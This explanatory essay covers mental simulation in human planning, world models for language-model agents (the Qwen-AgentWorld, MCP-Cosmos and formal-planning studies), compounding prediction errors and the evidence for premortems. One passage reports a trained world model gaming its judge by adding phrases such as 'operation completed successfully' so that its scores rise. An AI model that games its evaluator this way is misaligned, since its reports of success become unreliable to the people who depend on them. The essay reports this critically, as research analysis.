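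Klein (1993) describes a review which suggests that missing factors are a common cause of mistakes. It covered about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses, who admitted to choosing wrongly in 25 cases. The reviewers put 21 of these down to lack of experience. Typically the person named a cause they hadn't appreciated. One fairly new commander judged a building fire controllable, unaware that a small fire can badly weaken the type of frame the building had, called balloon construction. The roof soon became unstable.

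In another case, a flight engineer had forgotten a fact he learned in training. During a simulated flight, he saw that an engine's oil pressure was low and reduced its power. This cut the flow of fuel, which helps cool the engine, so the engine grew hotter. He didn't remember that reducing power could have this effect, so he took the heat as a sign that the oil system was about to fail and shut the engine down.

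The review can't show how common such errors are, because it includes only the ones people recognised and admitted. It also relies on hindsight, which makes a missing factor easy to name.

### Laboratory studies

Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) reviews several laboratory experiments on how people simulate physical events. In one of her own, she asked people which way a given pulley would turn when someone pulled the free end of a rope running through three pulleys. In a real system all three turn at once, so if people pictured the whole system in motion, they should answer equally fast about each. Instead, they took longer for the middle pulley than for the upper one, and longest for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and at the parts before it in the chain, but not at the parts after it. Hegarty concludes that people simulate a machine piece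 by piece, starting where the movement starts. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), a critical review, calls this a weak theory of simulation because it only has people trace a chain of interactions between pairs of parts.

In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman reported a strict limit on how many imagined objects people can move at once. Participants watched one or two balls bounce and then vanish, and judged when each would have hit the ground. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), they were good at this with one ball and bad with two. The researchers had expected a limit of three or four. Two balls were slightly easier when they moved in tandem, but offering money for correct answers made no apparent difference. The results fitted a model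 in which people move one imagined ball and then the other.

This doesn't contradict Klein's three factors, because a person can consider three causes one at a time. But it suggests that imagined plans may be weakest where two things change at once. Someone checking a plan to move a database might correctly picture records being copied and, separately, customers placing orders, but fail to picture orders arriving during the copying. This is only a guess, because the experiments tested how people imagine bouncing balls, not plans.

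Simulation can also give people answers they don't otherwise know. Hegarty describes an experiment in which Schwartz and Black asked people whether a wide glass or a narrow one, filled to the same height, would pour first when tilted. Most people answered incorrectly, but when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass until the imagined water would pour, they were almost always correct. In another experiment, people working out how a row of gears would turn began by imagining each gear, then noticed that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions and used that rule from then on. So simulation is one of several methods, and it sometimes helps people discover a quicker one.

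The experiments closest to the problem of the missing rope test which objects people include in a simulation. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people start with almost nothing and add an object only when the imagined path is about to meet it. Another theory is that people choose in advance the objects that matter most to the result. In the just-in-time model, a person imagines a step, looks at that part of the scene, adds whatever is in the way, and continues. Objects that haven't mattered for a while tend to drop out of memory.

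They first tested this on data from an earlier study in which people planned a route through a maze with most of its walls hidden. People could reveal a wall by moving the mouse over it. In two experiments, the new model's predictions of which walls people would reveal had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what they did, where 1 is a perfect match. The older theory's predictions had correlations of 0.65 and 0.74.

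Chen and colleagues then had people predict where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles, and tested their memory of where the obstacles were. The ball would hit some obstacles without changing which of five bins it landed in. It would hit others only about half the time, but those could change the result a great deal. People remembered the first kind better, as the new model predicted. The new model's correlation with their memory was 0.84, while the older theory's was −0.65, so the older theory tended to predict the opposite of what people did.

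If the model is right, people save mental effort by simulating only what their imagined path touches. On randomly generated mazes, a program that worked this way kept fewer objects in memory, on average, than one that chose its objects in advance. The risk is overlooking something off the path, including an obstacle or opening that would change which route is best.

These tasks were much easier than a rescue, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only one object moved, only a few things mattered, and people could see all of them either immediately or by moving the mouse. A person whose imagined path ran through a wall could see the wall, but the overpass commander couldn't see in advance that the belt would slip.

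### Turning the method into a procedure for an agent

A language-model agent can follow Klein and Crandall's steps in writing:

1. Measure the starting state, and write down what must be true when the job is finished.
2. List the factors that could stop the job, such as disk space, memory, time, permissions and other programs using the same machine.
3. Write the actions in order. For each one, note its preconditions (what must be true for it to work), what it uses up, and the state it should leave behind.
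4. Apply the three tests. Check that each step starts from the state the previous one leaves, that the last state is the one the user needs, and that no step is missing or unnecessary.
5. Go through the steps from the start and stop at the first precondition that fails. Repair the plan and go through it again, or drop it.

The third step resembles the chains of actions and predicted states that Deng and colleagues trained their agent to write. These chains had no clear advantage over plans in ordinary prose, so the format alone may not help much.

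Suppose an agent has to copy a 200 GB database table to a disk with 300 GB free. The table's indexes, which let the database find a row without reading the whole table, will need another 120 GB on the new disk.

A careless agent sees that 200 gigabytes of data will fit in 300 gigabytes of free space and starts copying. At 50 megabytes a second, the copy takes a little over an hour and succeeds, but the disk fills up while the agent is building the indexes. This is a latent failure, because the mistake was in the plan from the beginning but caused no visible trouble until the last step. Any other program that writes to the disk may now fail as well.

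An agent that writes down the space at each step can find the problem before copying anything:

| Step | Space needed | Free before | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the empty table | almost none | 300 GB | 300 GB |
| Copy the rows | 200 GB | 300 GB | 100 GB |
| Build the indexes | 120 GB | 100 GB | 20 GB short |

Once the agent has listed what each step needs, it can add 200 and 120 and see that the total is more than 300. Like the people who found the rule for gears, it doesn't have to imagine anything.

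The check works only if the agent has included the indexes and the space they take. An agent that leaves out the indexing step, or notes only that it takes 40 minutes, will pass its own plan however often it rereads it. The test for completeness helps if the agent asks what the finished table must have, because the company's website would be very slow without indexes. Working backwards from the finished state is a good way to prompt that question.

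The agent also needs to simulate the repair. Suppose it deletes 25 GB of old files, leaving 325 GB free for a job it estimates will need 320 GB. Many database programs also write temporary files while they sort the entries for an index. If those files take up 30 GB at the busiest moment, the job needs 350 GB and fails at the same step as before. Putting the indexes on a second disk with plenty of room would have prevented this, even if the agent didn't know about the temporary files.

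### Which limits an agent shares

An agent that keeps written notes need not stop at three factors or six steps. It can list forty steps with a running total for each of ten resources, and have a program do the arithmetic. It can also track two things that change at once by giving each its own column.

An agent should be wary of grouping steps as experts do, because experts group them to save human memory. In the example, "move the table" would be a natural group, but it would hide the step that fails. An agent can write out "copy the rows" and "build the indexes" separately. But a longer simulation isn't always better, because each predicted state may be slightly wrong and the errors can build up.

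An agent that keeps notes can still leave something out. A language model may well answer correctly when asked whether indexes take up space, yet not think of it while planning the copy, much as the flight engineer had learned about fuel and cooling but didn't think of them when it mattered. Whether agents fail this way, and how often, needs to be measured. The glass experiment doesn't settle the question, because people seem to have got the right answer from a feel for tilting and weight, and a language model writing out steps in words may have nothing comparable.

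The most direct remedy is for the agent to inspect the actual system. In the model proposed by Chen and colleagues, people keep checking the imagined path against the scene in front of them. An agent has to run a command to see its scene. Here it could ask the old database for the total size of the table with its indexes. If the table and indexes take up as much room there as they will on the new disk, the answer is 320 GB, which includes the space for the indexes even if the agent hadn't thought of them. Measuring only the rows would give 200 GB and miss the problem.

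The agent could also run the job on a hundredth of the rows and watch disk use. The trial would use about 3.2 GB, which again suggests 320 GB for the full job. Unlike a simulation, a trial can expose a factor that nobody listed. It can still mislead, because the database may sort such a small index entirely in memory and create temporary files only in the full job.

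## How accurately agents predict the results of their actions

If the agent copying the database table had expected the indexes to take 60 GB instead of 120 GB, it would have estimated a total of 260 GB and started a job that was bound to fill the disk. A simulation's usefulness therefore depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the agent can get those predictions in several ways.

### Where the predictions come from

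The simplest way for an agent to predict the result of an action is to do it in its own reasoning. Before running a command, the language model might write that the command will fail because a folder doesn't exist yet, and create the folder first. This needs no extra parts, but the agent decides when to predict and how precisely.

Alternatively, the harness can give a language model the current state and a possible action in a separate call, and ask only for the next state. Researchers were doing this by 2023. Van Duijn and colleagues describe WebDreamer, a 2024 system for using websites. Its language model proposes several actions, drops the unnecessary ones, predicts what each of the others would lead to, and scores the results. The agent takes the highest-scoring action and starts again from the real page, so its next prediction doesn't build on an imagined one. *Language Models Learn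 to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research. A language model reads records of past experiments and predicts how proposed ones will turn out. The system then runs a few of the most promising and adds their real results to the records.

The world model can also be a separate model trained to predict what an action will do. WebDreamer's developers trained a fairly small one on 3.1 million examples. To collect them, they had a program browse the web at random and another model describe how each page changed.

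An agent can also predict the results of its actions with an ordinary computer program. In WorldCoder, another 2024 system, a language model writes Python code that computes the next state, and keeps correcting the code until its output is right. Each prediction then takes little compute, and a person can read the code to see what rules the agent is using. *Mind-Studio* (2026) takes this approach to Atari games and compares the predicted screens with the real ones pixel by pixel. Programs are much better suited to games with a few exact rules than to the web.

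In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), an agent started out knowing only which actions it could take. Every few games it revised a plain-language list of rules it had inferred, and it used the list to predict what each possible move would do. Its success rates were 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. In Minesweeper, a version that kept no rules hardly improved, which is good evidence that the rules mattered. A version given the correct rules at the start won only 26% of its Minesweeper games, but it had no training, so this doesn't show that inferred rules are better than correct ones.

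### Training a model to predict environments

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained two language models to serve as world models for agents, predicting what an environment sends back after an agent acts. The training was unusually broad, covering seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, web search, outside tools such as databases, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the models predict a text description of the screen.

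Across the project, the team used more than ten million records of agents and people interacting with real environments. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to continue each record with the environment's real response. Many responses only repeat the request, so the team had the model learn mainly from those that contained something new. This stage also included texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because a model can't imitate a hospital's computer system without some medical knowledge.
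2. The model learned to reason before predicting, from about 7,100 worked examples.
3. The model practised on about 92,000 further examples with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from another language model, which scored the predictions. The rest came from programs that checked exact answers where this was possible.

In the third stage, the model learned to inflate its scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The team countered this partly with the exact checks. Such a world model would be unreliable for checking an agent's plans, because it would tend to predict success whether or not the plan worked.

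To test the finished models, the team ran five strong agents on existing benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. In each of the resulting 2,170 test questions, a model was given the record up to some point and the agent's next action, and had to predict the environment's response. GPT-5.2 compared the prediction with the real response and scored the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The contents of a file the agent had written had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible because nobody could predict it.

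On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the same model without the special training. The smaller one rose from 47.7 to 56.4. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. The training helped a lot, especially for the smaller model. But the larger model beat GPT-5.4 by only 0.4 points, so the abstract's statement that it "significantly outperforms" the best existing models is too strong.

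These scores are ratings, so 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the predictions were right. They also varied by environment, with a best score of 70.1 for outside tools but only 37.8 for web search, where a model would have to know what is on the web at that moment. All three judges tested rated the predictions highest for format and consistency and lowest for factual accuracy. This is a problem for an agent checking its plan, because a prediction with the wrong contents may still look like a real response.

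### From better predictions to better actions

The Qwen Team also tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on prediction alone, in single responses without tools, and then tested it as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model also improved on three benchmarks of a kind that its prediction training had not included.

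To find out why, the team read the agent's reasoning on the terminal tasks and compared each explicit prediction of what would happen with what did happen. The share of predictions that were right in substance rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% afterwards.

These percentages leave out every turn on which the agent acted without making a prediction. Each version of the agent also predicted the results of its own actions, so the two weren't tested on the same commands. If the trained version chose simpler commands, it would look more accurate without understanding terminals any better.

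One task shows how a correct prediction can change a plan. The agent had to set up a mailing list so that emails to a sign-up address reached Mailman, the list software. The mail server, Postfix, uses one setting to route mail for an address and another to list the local addresses it accepts. Both versions of the agent set up the delivery route, and both got an unknown-recipient error.

The untrained version wrongly predicted that Postfix would choose the route before checking the recipient, and that setting the route would therefore be enough. It kept switching between routing settings, never changed the list of accepted addresses, and ran out of time. The trained version predicted that Postfix would reject an unknown recipient before choosing a route. It added the sign-up address to the accepted list and passed every test.

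The second agent found the missing precondition, that Postfix must already accept the address, only after it saw the error message. A good prediction helped it repair the plan, but it didn't foresee the failure. The team chose this example as an illustration, so the case isn't evidence of how often such repairs happen.

The team considers the rise in accuracy direct evidence that the agent did better because it learned to predict before acting. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no comparison group that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. Predicting a terminal's output takes careful reasoning and close attention to a long record, and practicing those skills would help even an agent that never made predictions. The team also cites a 2026 study by Shrivastava and others that comes closer to isolating the effect of prediction. In that study,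 adding practice at predicting the terminal's output to an agent's ordinary reinforcement learning roughly doubled its performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### How errors accumulate

An agent that checks a whole plan in advance has to predict several results in a row. If each prediction is right with probability *a*, and the predictions are independent, the chance that all *n* are right is *aⁿ*. For six predictions at 78.3% each, this is 0.783⁶, or about 23%.

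| Accuracy of each prediction | All six right | All forty right |
|---|---|---|
| 69.9% | 12% | almost never |
| 78.3% | 23% | almost never |
| 95% | 74% | 13% |
| 99% | 94% | 67% |

By this calculation, the training nearly doubled the agent's chance of getting six predictions right. To have a 90% chance, the agent would need to get each prediction right about 98.3% of the time.

The calculation is only an illustration, because real predictions aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands Postfix will probably get several predictions about Postfix wrong in the same task and few wrong elsewhere. When mistakes cluster like this, more sequences contain none. With an average accuracy of 78.3%, the share of six-prediction sequences that are entirely right could be anywhere from zero, if every sequence contains a mistake, to 78.3%, if the agent gets every prediction wrong in the other sequences.

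The Qwen Team also measured accuracy with the agent seeing each action's real result before predicting the next. In a simulation, each prediction has to start from the one before. A prediction that was right in substance but left out a detail could cause an error in the next one, which would make long simulations worse than the formula suggests. But a wrong prediction doesn't always matter. If an agent expects a copy to take an hour and it takes two, the plan may still work.

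*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) illustrates this last point. It combines an agent's own predictions with a second world model, and estimates with the independence formula that this lowers the chance of at least one error in ten steps from 97.8% to 75.3%. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini as the planner, adding the second model reduced the share of made-up states from 17.6% to 3.5%. However, the agent completed every task with or without the second model. The tasks were apparently easy enough that wrong states did no harm, so the test can't establish whether the extra accuracy is useful.

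How fast errors build up depends heavily on the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) tested a language model trained to simulate text-based worlds, such as a household where the agent types commands to pick things up and open cupboards. In three worlds with clear rules, the model scored between 91% and 96% on a measure of whether action sequences planned in the simulation also worked in the real environment. In more open-ended worlds, the simulation tended to drift from the real environment, though giving the model some real observations greatly reduced the drift.

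Simulations do much worse when other people are acting too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had language models predict the board in Diplomacy, a strategy game where players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. After five steps, with each model working from its own earlier predictions, most models almost never predicted the whole board correctly. Models trained on records of the game accumulated errors more slowly. An agent moving a database that customers are using has a milder version of this problem, because it has to predict what the customers will do as well as what its own commands will do.

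One remedy is to predict in fewer, larger steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that make coarse predictions over long periods and so have fewer chances to carry an error into the next step. In a second test in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained models forecast prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They were more accurate when they predicted the price 24 hours ahead directly than when they worked towards it step by step. But a single forecast for a whole plan doesn't show which step will fail. The agent with the database could estimate the total disk space directly, separately add up estimates for each step, and investigate if the two totals differ.

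Looking up information can also help agents predict more accurately. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found that language models are unreliable at simulating long computer tasks, partly because their knowledge is fixed at training. They had the model read relevant tutorials before predicting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that a planner also track how uncertain its predictions are and look only as far ahead as those predictions justify. It adds that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

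### Plans checked against exact rules

When an agent's plan fails in a real environment, it can be hard to tell whether the agent predicted badly or lacked information. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) removed most of this uncertainty by giving the models all the rules. It used 50 small planning tasks, written in a formal language that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. The models saw only a plain English description, and a program used the formal version to check every action they proposed.

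The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, assigning traffic to servers, and moving hospital patients between beds. One rule was that a server must have spare capacity before it can take more traffic. The shortest solutions ranged from 2 to 63 actions, and ten tasks had no solution.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in a total of 1,800 attempts. In some attempts the model wrote a complete plan, while in others it worked as an agent, taking one action at a time, and could check the current state at any point. An attempt ended if an action's preconditions weren't met.

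The best result for complete plans was 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, by GPT-4o when told to reason step by step. The best agent, also using GPT-4o, solved 16. The agents need not have done worse, because any of them could have read the description, worked out a whole plan and then carried it out. Instead they chose one action at a time, and they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure.

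Ignored preconditions were the main cause of failure. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of complete plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point. About two-thirds of the agents' attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Since the models had the rules, the most likely explanation is that they failed to track what their earlier actions had changed. For example, moving a patient in the hospital tasks leaves the old bed dirty, and a planner that doesn't account for this may put the next patient in it.

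The models also rarely identified impossible tasks, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Thirteen of those 32 were on a single task, in which a robot had to carry balls but could never pick one up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly called a task impossible once.

More elaborate thinking didn't reliably help. In a strategy called Tree of Thoughts, the model tries several ways of continuing a plan, scores each one, and keeps the best two. This strategy used the most tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), about 22 times as many as simply asking for a plan. Averaged over the four models, it solved 27.5% of the solvable tasks, while simply asking solved 35%. The search depends on accurate scores, and the scores came from the same model that lost track of the state. Reasoning step by step used about three times as many tokens as simply asking and solved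 47.5%. With only 40 solvable tasks, however, none of these differences was statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. It's still worth testing a new agent for this failure. They recommend having a separate program block any action whose preconditions aren't met. In their tasks, this would turn a fatal mistake into an error message, but they didn't test whether the agents would then recover.

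### Agents with a world model to consult

Good predictions don't automatically lead to good decisions. Qian and colleagues found that agents often gained nothing even from a perfect simulator. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested agents with imperfect simulators on 24 tasks that required tools from two or three services. Their ordinary agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last tool call. The others planned all their calls in advance, using a world model's predictions of what each tool would return, and then carried out the plan without revising it. Some of these agents simulated one sequence of calls, and others searched through many. Another language model, o4-mini, scored the results.

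For each of two planning models, the table compares the ordinary agent with the world-model agent that scored best overall. In both cases the world model was gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose language model.

| Planning model | World model | Task fulfilled | Correct tool inputs | Overall score | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | none | 46.8 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b | 32.8 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 2.4 |
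| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 66.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | 41.8 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 7.1 |

With a world model, the agents gave the tools better inputs and made far fewer calls, none of which failed, but they did less of what the user had asked for. The world model still raised the overall score when the planning model was the weaker one, but with the stronger planning model, the agent without a world model scored higher.

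Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the overall score undervalues efficiency. When they add a measure that rewards successful calls and fewer of them, the world-model agents score higher with both planners. Rewarding fewer calls is reasonable if calls are expensive or risky, but an agent can also make few calls because it gives up early and leaves the user's task unfinished. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the agents that gained a world model could no longer react to real results. An agent that simulated its next few calls and then checked the real results might have kept both advantages.

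The experiment also included a small world model trained specifically on tool use. It mostly did worse than the general-purpose language models, so its specialized training didn't fully make up for the knowledge in a larger model.

World models have helped agents more clearly as places to practise. The Qwen Team trained an agent to collect information in invented worlds, using Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate a search engine. The agent's score on a test using the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent that practised with a real search engine reached 45.6. The team had the simulated engine leave answers out of its summaries, so the agent learned to open and read the pages. When the team simulated other tools without detailed instructions about the starting state and how each tool should respond, practice helped little, and on one benchmark the agent got slightly worse. An agent checking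 its own plan also needs an accurate starting state.

### The dispute over whether language models can simulate

Some researchers think language models lack the kind of knowledge a simulation needs. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

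In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun argues that predicting the next word works because text consists of separate symbols that are easy to compress, which isn't true of the physical world. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensor data, and to predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail. LeCun has a financial interest in the question because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build such systems. The Qwen Team also has a stake in it because it makes language models.

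Much of this argument doesn't apply to an agent that works with databases, because both its actions and their results are text. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that LeCun accepts that language models can write code but calls them useless for "real signals" such as video and industrial sensors. His broader statement about agents is hard to reconcile with the terminal results, where the Qwen agent's explicit predictions were right about 70% of the time even before its extra training.

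Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from patterns in data, whereas people reason from theories about what causes what. On this view, a language model might predict that a full disk will stop a database because it has read many accounts of this happening, but fail when nobody has written about the cause.

The Qwen Team thinks language models can learn to simulate. They cite a 2025 proof by Richens and others that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof doesn't show that today's agents qualify, or that their world models are accurate enough to check a long plan. The team also has more direct evidence from training a model to predict only terminals. Its score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores for software projects, web search and outside tools rose by between 5 and 12 points. They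 conclude that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. They may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten steps of reinforcement learning. That is very fast for learning how the world works, so the model may instead have learned to use what it already knew, or to write what the judge rewarded.

The mail-server case doesn't settle the matter either. The trained agent reasoned correctly about which of two steps comes first, which is a kind of causal knowledge, but it may have been recalling Postfix's documentation, which explains how the program handles mail. The distinction matters when an agent works with an undocumented system or one whose rules have changed, though not to someone who only wants the mail server to work.

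A better test is to change the action and see whether the prediction changes as it should. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* reports such a test in Diplomacy, where replacing one player's order with a different one only sometimes changes the result. GPT-6 models, given a prompt but no special training, predicted a change in most of the cases where there was none. Giving them the other players' real orders didn't help. This is evidence that even very capable language models can't yet trace the effects of an action in every setting, though Diplomacy is a hard one because so many orders interact.

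Developers can easily run the same test on an agent that manages a database by asking it how much disk space a job will need with the indexes, without them, and if someone renames the table first. If the indexes take up 120 GB, leaving them out should lower the estimate by that amount, while renaming the table should not change it.

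## Running a premortem with people, and the evidence that it helps

Someone who simulates a plan from start to finish can still leave out a factor that matters, as the overpass commander left out how loosely a ladder belt would fit. In a premortem, planners instead assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. Klein and his colleagues devised the exercise for project teams, but people now write similar prompts for language models.

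Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The premortem that Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* uses this approach. The team assumes its project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique it asks what might go wrong.

### Klein's procedure

Klein's article gives the core of the exercise. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a one-page guide from the US National Weather Service, adds timings and a follow-up step from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. Together they give this sequence:

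1. The leader presents the plan and makes sure that everyone knows it. The exercise then takes about an hour.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. In the NWS version, the leader pretends to see this in a crystal ball, which shows a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball doesn't show the cause. (A different crystal-ball exercise is for questioning an explanation, not a plan.)
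3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet about.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. Someone records it on a whiteboard, and the group keeps going round until it has every reason.
5. The team changes the plan to deal with the two or three most worrying problems, and arranges another meeting about the rest.
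6. Every three or four months, the team takes out the list and looks for signs that any of the problems is developing.

Klein describes a session about software for military planners of air campaigns. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field, where people needed quick results. It turned out the developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

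In another session, a senior executive said that a research project had "failed" because the team hadn't had time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned a deadline in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager quickly changed the schedule.

In both sessions, someone in the room already had the missing information. They needed a reason to share it, and didn't have to imagine anything new. Klein chose both cases to illustrate his method, so they can't show how often a premortem turns up something this useful.

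### Two explanations of how it works

One explanation is that treating failure as certain makes people search harder for its causes. According to the NWS guide, people who worry about a plan in the usual way unconsciously limit their thinking because they still assume it will work. Someone asked "Could this fail?" can answer "Probably not" and stop there, but has to find a cause when told that the plan did fail.

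The other explanation is that the exercise makes dissent acceptable. At the start of a project, a person who points out flaws can look disloyal. In an interview quoted in *Pre-Mortem Analysis* (Armbruster, Moran and Shirley, 2014), Klein says that in a premortem the critic no longer looks like a bad teammate, because everyone has the job of thinking about failure. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes team members competing to raise the most worrying problem.

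As part of a class on premortems at a 2022 conference on naturalistic decision-making, Klein showed his audience how people keep quiet about problems they notice. He gave them time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott (2023) had noticed oddities in the order of events but dismissed them. About twenty years earlier, she had attended a premortem that Klein led and felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. In that meeting, the social pressure that usually keeps people quiet encouraged criticism instead.

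If a premortem helps because people treat the failure as certain, it should also help someone planning alone. If it helps because it makes dissent acceptable, it should help mainly in groups where people are holding back concerns, and a manager might do as well by collecting anonymous comments.

### More reasons, and the misquoted 30%

People who say premortems work may mean that teams think of more reasons for failure, become less confident in the plan, or improve the plan. These are separate results, since a team can list many reasons for failure and change nothing, or lose confidence in a sound plan.

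Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the technique thin. The study most often cited as evidence that it helps people think of more reasons predates the technique. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had definitely happened with people who considered that it might happen. According to Collins, the first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

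Klein's 2007 article reports the result differently, stating that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out the discrepancy and notes that the article cites no other research. The word "correctly" changes the finding, because if a person lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, the three extra reasons could all be far-fetched. To count correct reasons, an experimenter would need events whose causes were known.

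The error began in Klein's article and then spread. Armbruster and colleagues, writing for people who run public health programmes, copied the sentence word for word and cited Klein, so their footnote leads readers to his article instead of the experiment.

Their guide also includes an example of why a long list of possible failures isn't enough. A council in Kansas that had won a grant to train public health workers used a premortem to list 32 ways it might fail. Some were specific enough to act on, such as hiring the wrong workforce specialist or missing a deadline and losing the funding. Others, such as "poor planning" and "lack of foresight", would fit almost any failed project.

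One later experiment did examine quality. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. According to Collins, they randomly formed teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave it 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

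The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks. The researchers had based the scenario on a real project with a serious problem its planners hadn't foreseen, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying that problem. Because the problem really happened, this result comes much closer than the 1989 study to showing that people can identify correct reasons.

But the experiment had 17 to 25 teams, depending on how many had four members and how many had six, so only about ten used each technique. We also can't tell from it which part of the premortem helped. In a premortem people write alone before they talk, and earlier research had found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working separately. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as brainstormers usually do, the advantage might come from the three minutes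 of silent writing and not from assuming failure.

### Less confidence

The main experiment on confidence is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 (swine flu) epidemic. The five conditions included running a premortem, critiquing the plan, listing its pros and cons, and listing only its cons.

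Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group, about twice as much as in the groups that listed pros and cons or only cons. The comparison with the cons-only group is the most informative, because both groups focused on the plan's faults but only the premortem group assumed that the plan had failed. Veinott and colleagues attributed the effect to the certainty of failure and to the focus on reasons for it.

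The students then had to think of solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group, so the size of the effect depends on when it is measured. The rise may have been justified, since a plan deserves more confidence once its flaws are fixed, but nobody carried out the plan to check.

Writers have overstated this finding too. The McKinsey Quarterly article says premortems reduce teams' overconfidence significantly more than other methods of criticism and risk analysis. The 2010 experiment is the closest match to that claim, but its students judged a plan for an epidemic rather than working on their own project. It also measured confidence, which is overconfidence only if it exceeds the plan's real chance of success.

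A decade later, Veinott's group partly replicated the result. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students an imaginary email from their university saying there might have been a security breach and they had five days to change their passwords. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. Some then did a premortem, some imagined that the plan had succeeded and explained why, and the rest did an unrelated task. When they rated their confidence again, the premortem group's had dropped significantly more than the others'. The other two groups did not differ from each other.

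No participants in this experiment listed possible problems without assuming failure, so it didn't retest the most informative comparison from 2010. According to the poster, the procedure led to better ideas, but the reported results are ratings of confidence and understanding. In a second experiment, with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence. This fits the idea that certainty matters even without a group, though a sample this small could easily miss a difference.

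A premortem may also lower confidence just because people have explained a failure. Psychologists have long known that explaining an imaginary event makes people think it is more likely, whatever the event is. This effect would lower confidence in good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose a team is 80% confident in its plans and 80% of them succeed. The team is perfectly calibrated on average, because its confidence matches its success rate. A premortem that lowers its confidence to 60% would make its calibration worse. Researchers have to see how the plans turn out to know whether lower confidence is an improvement.

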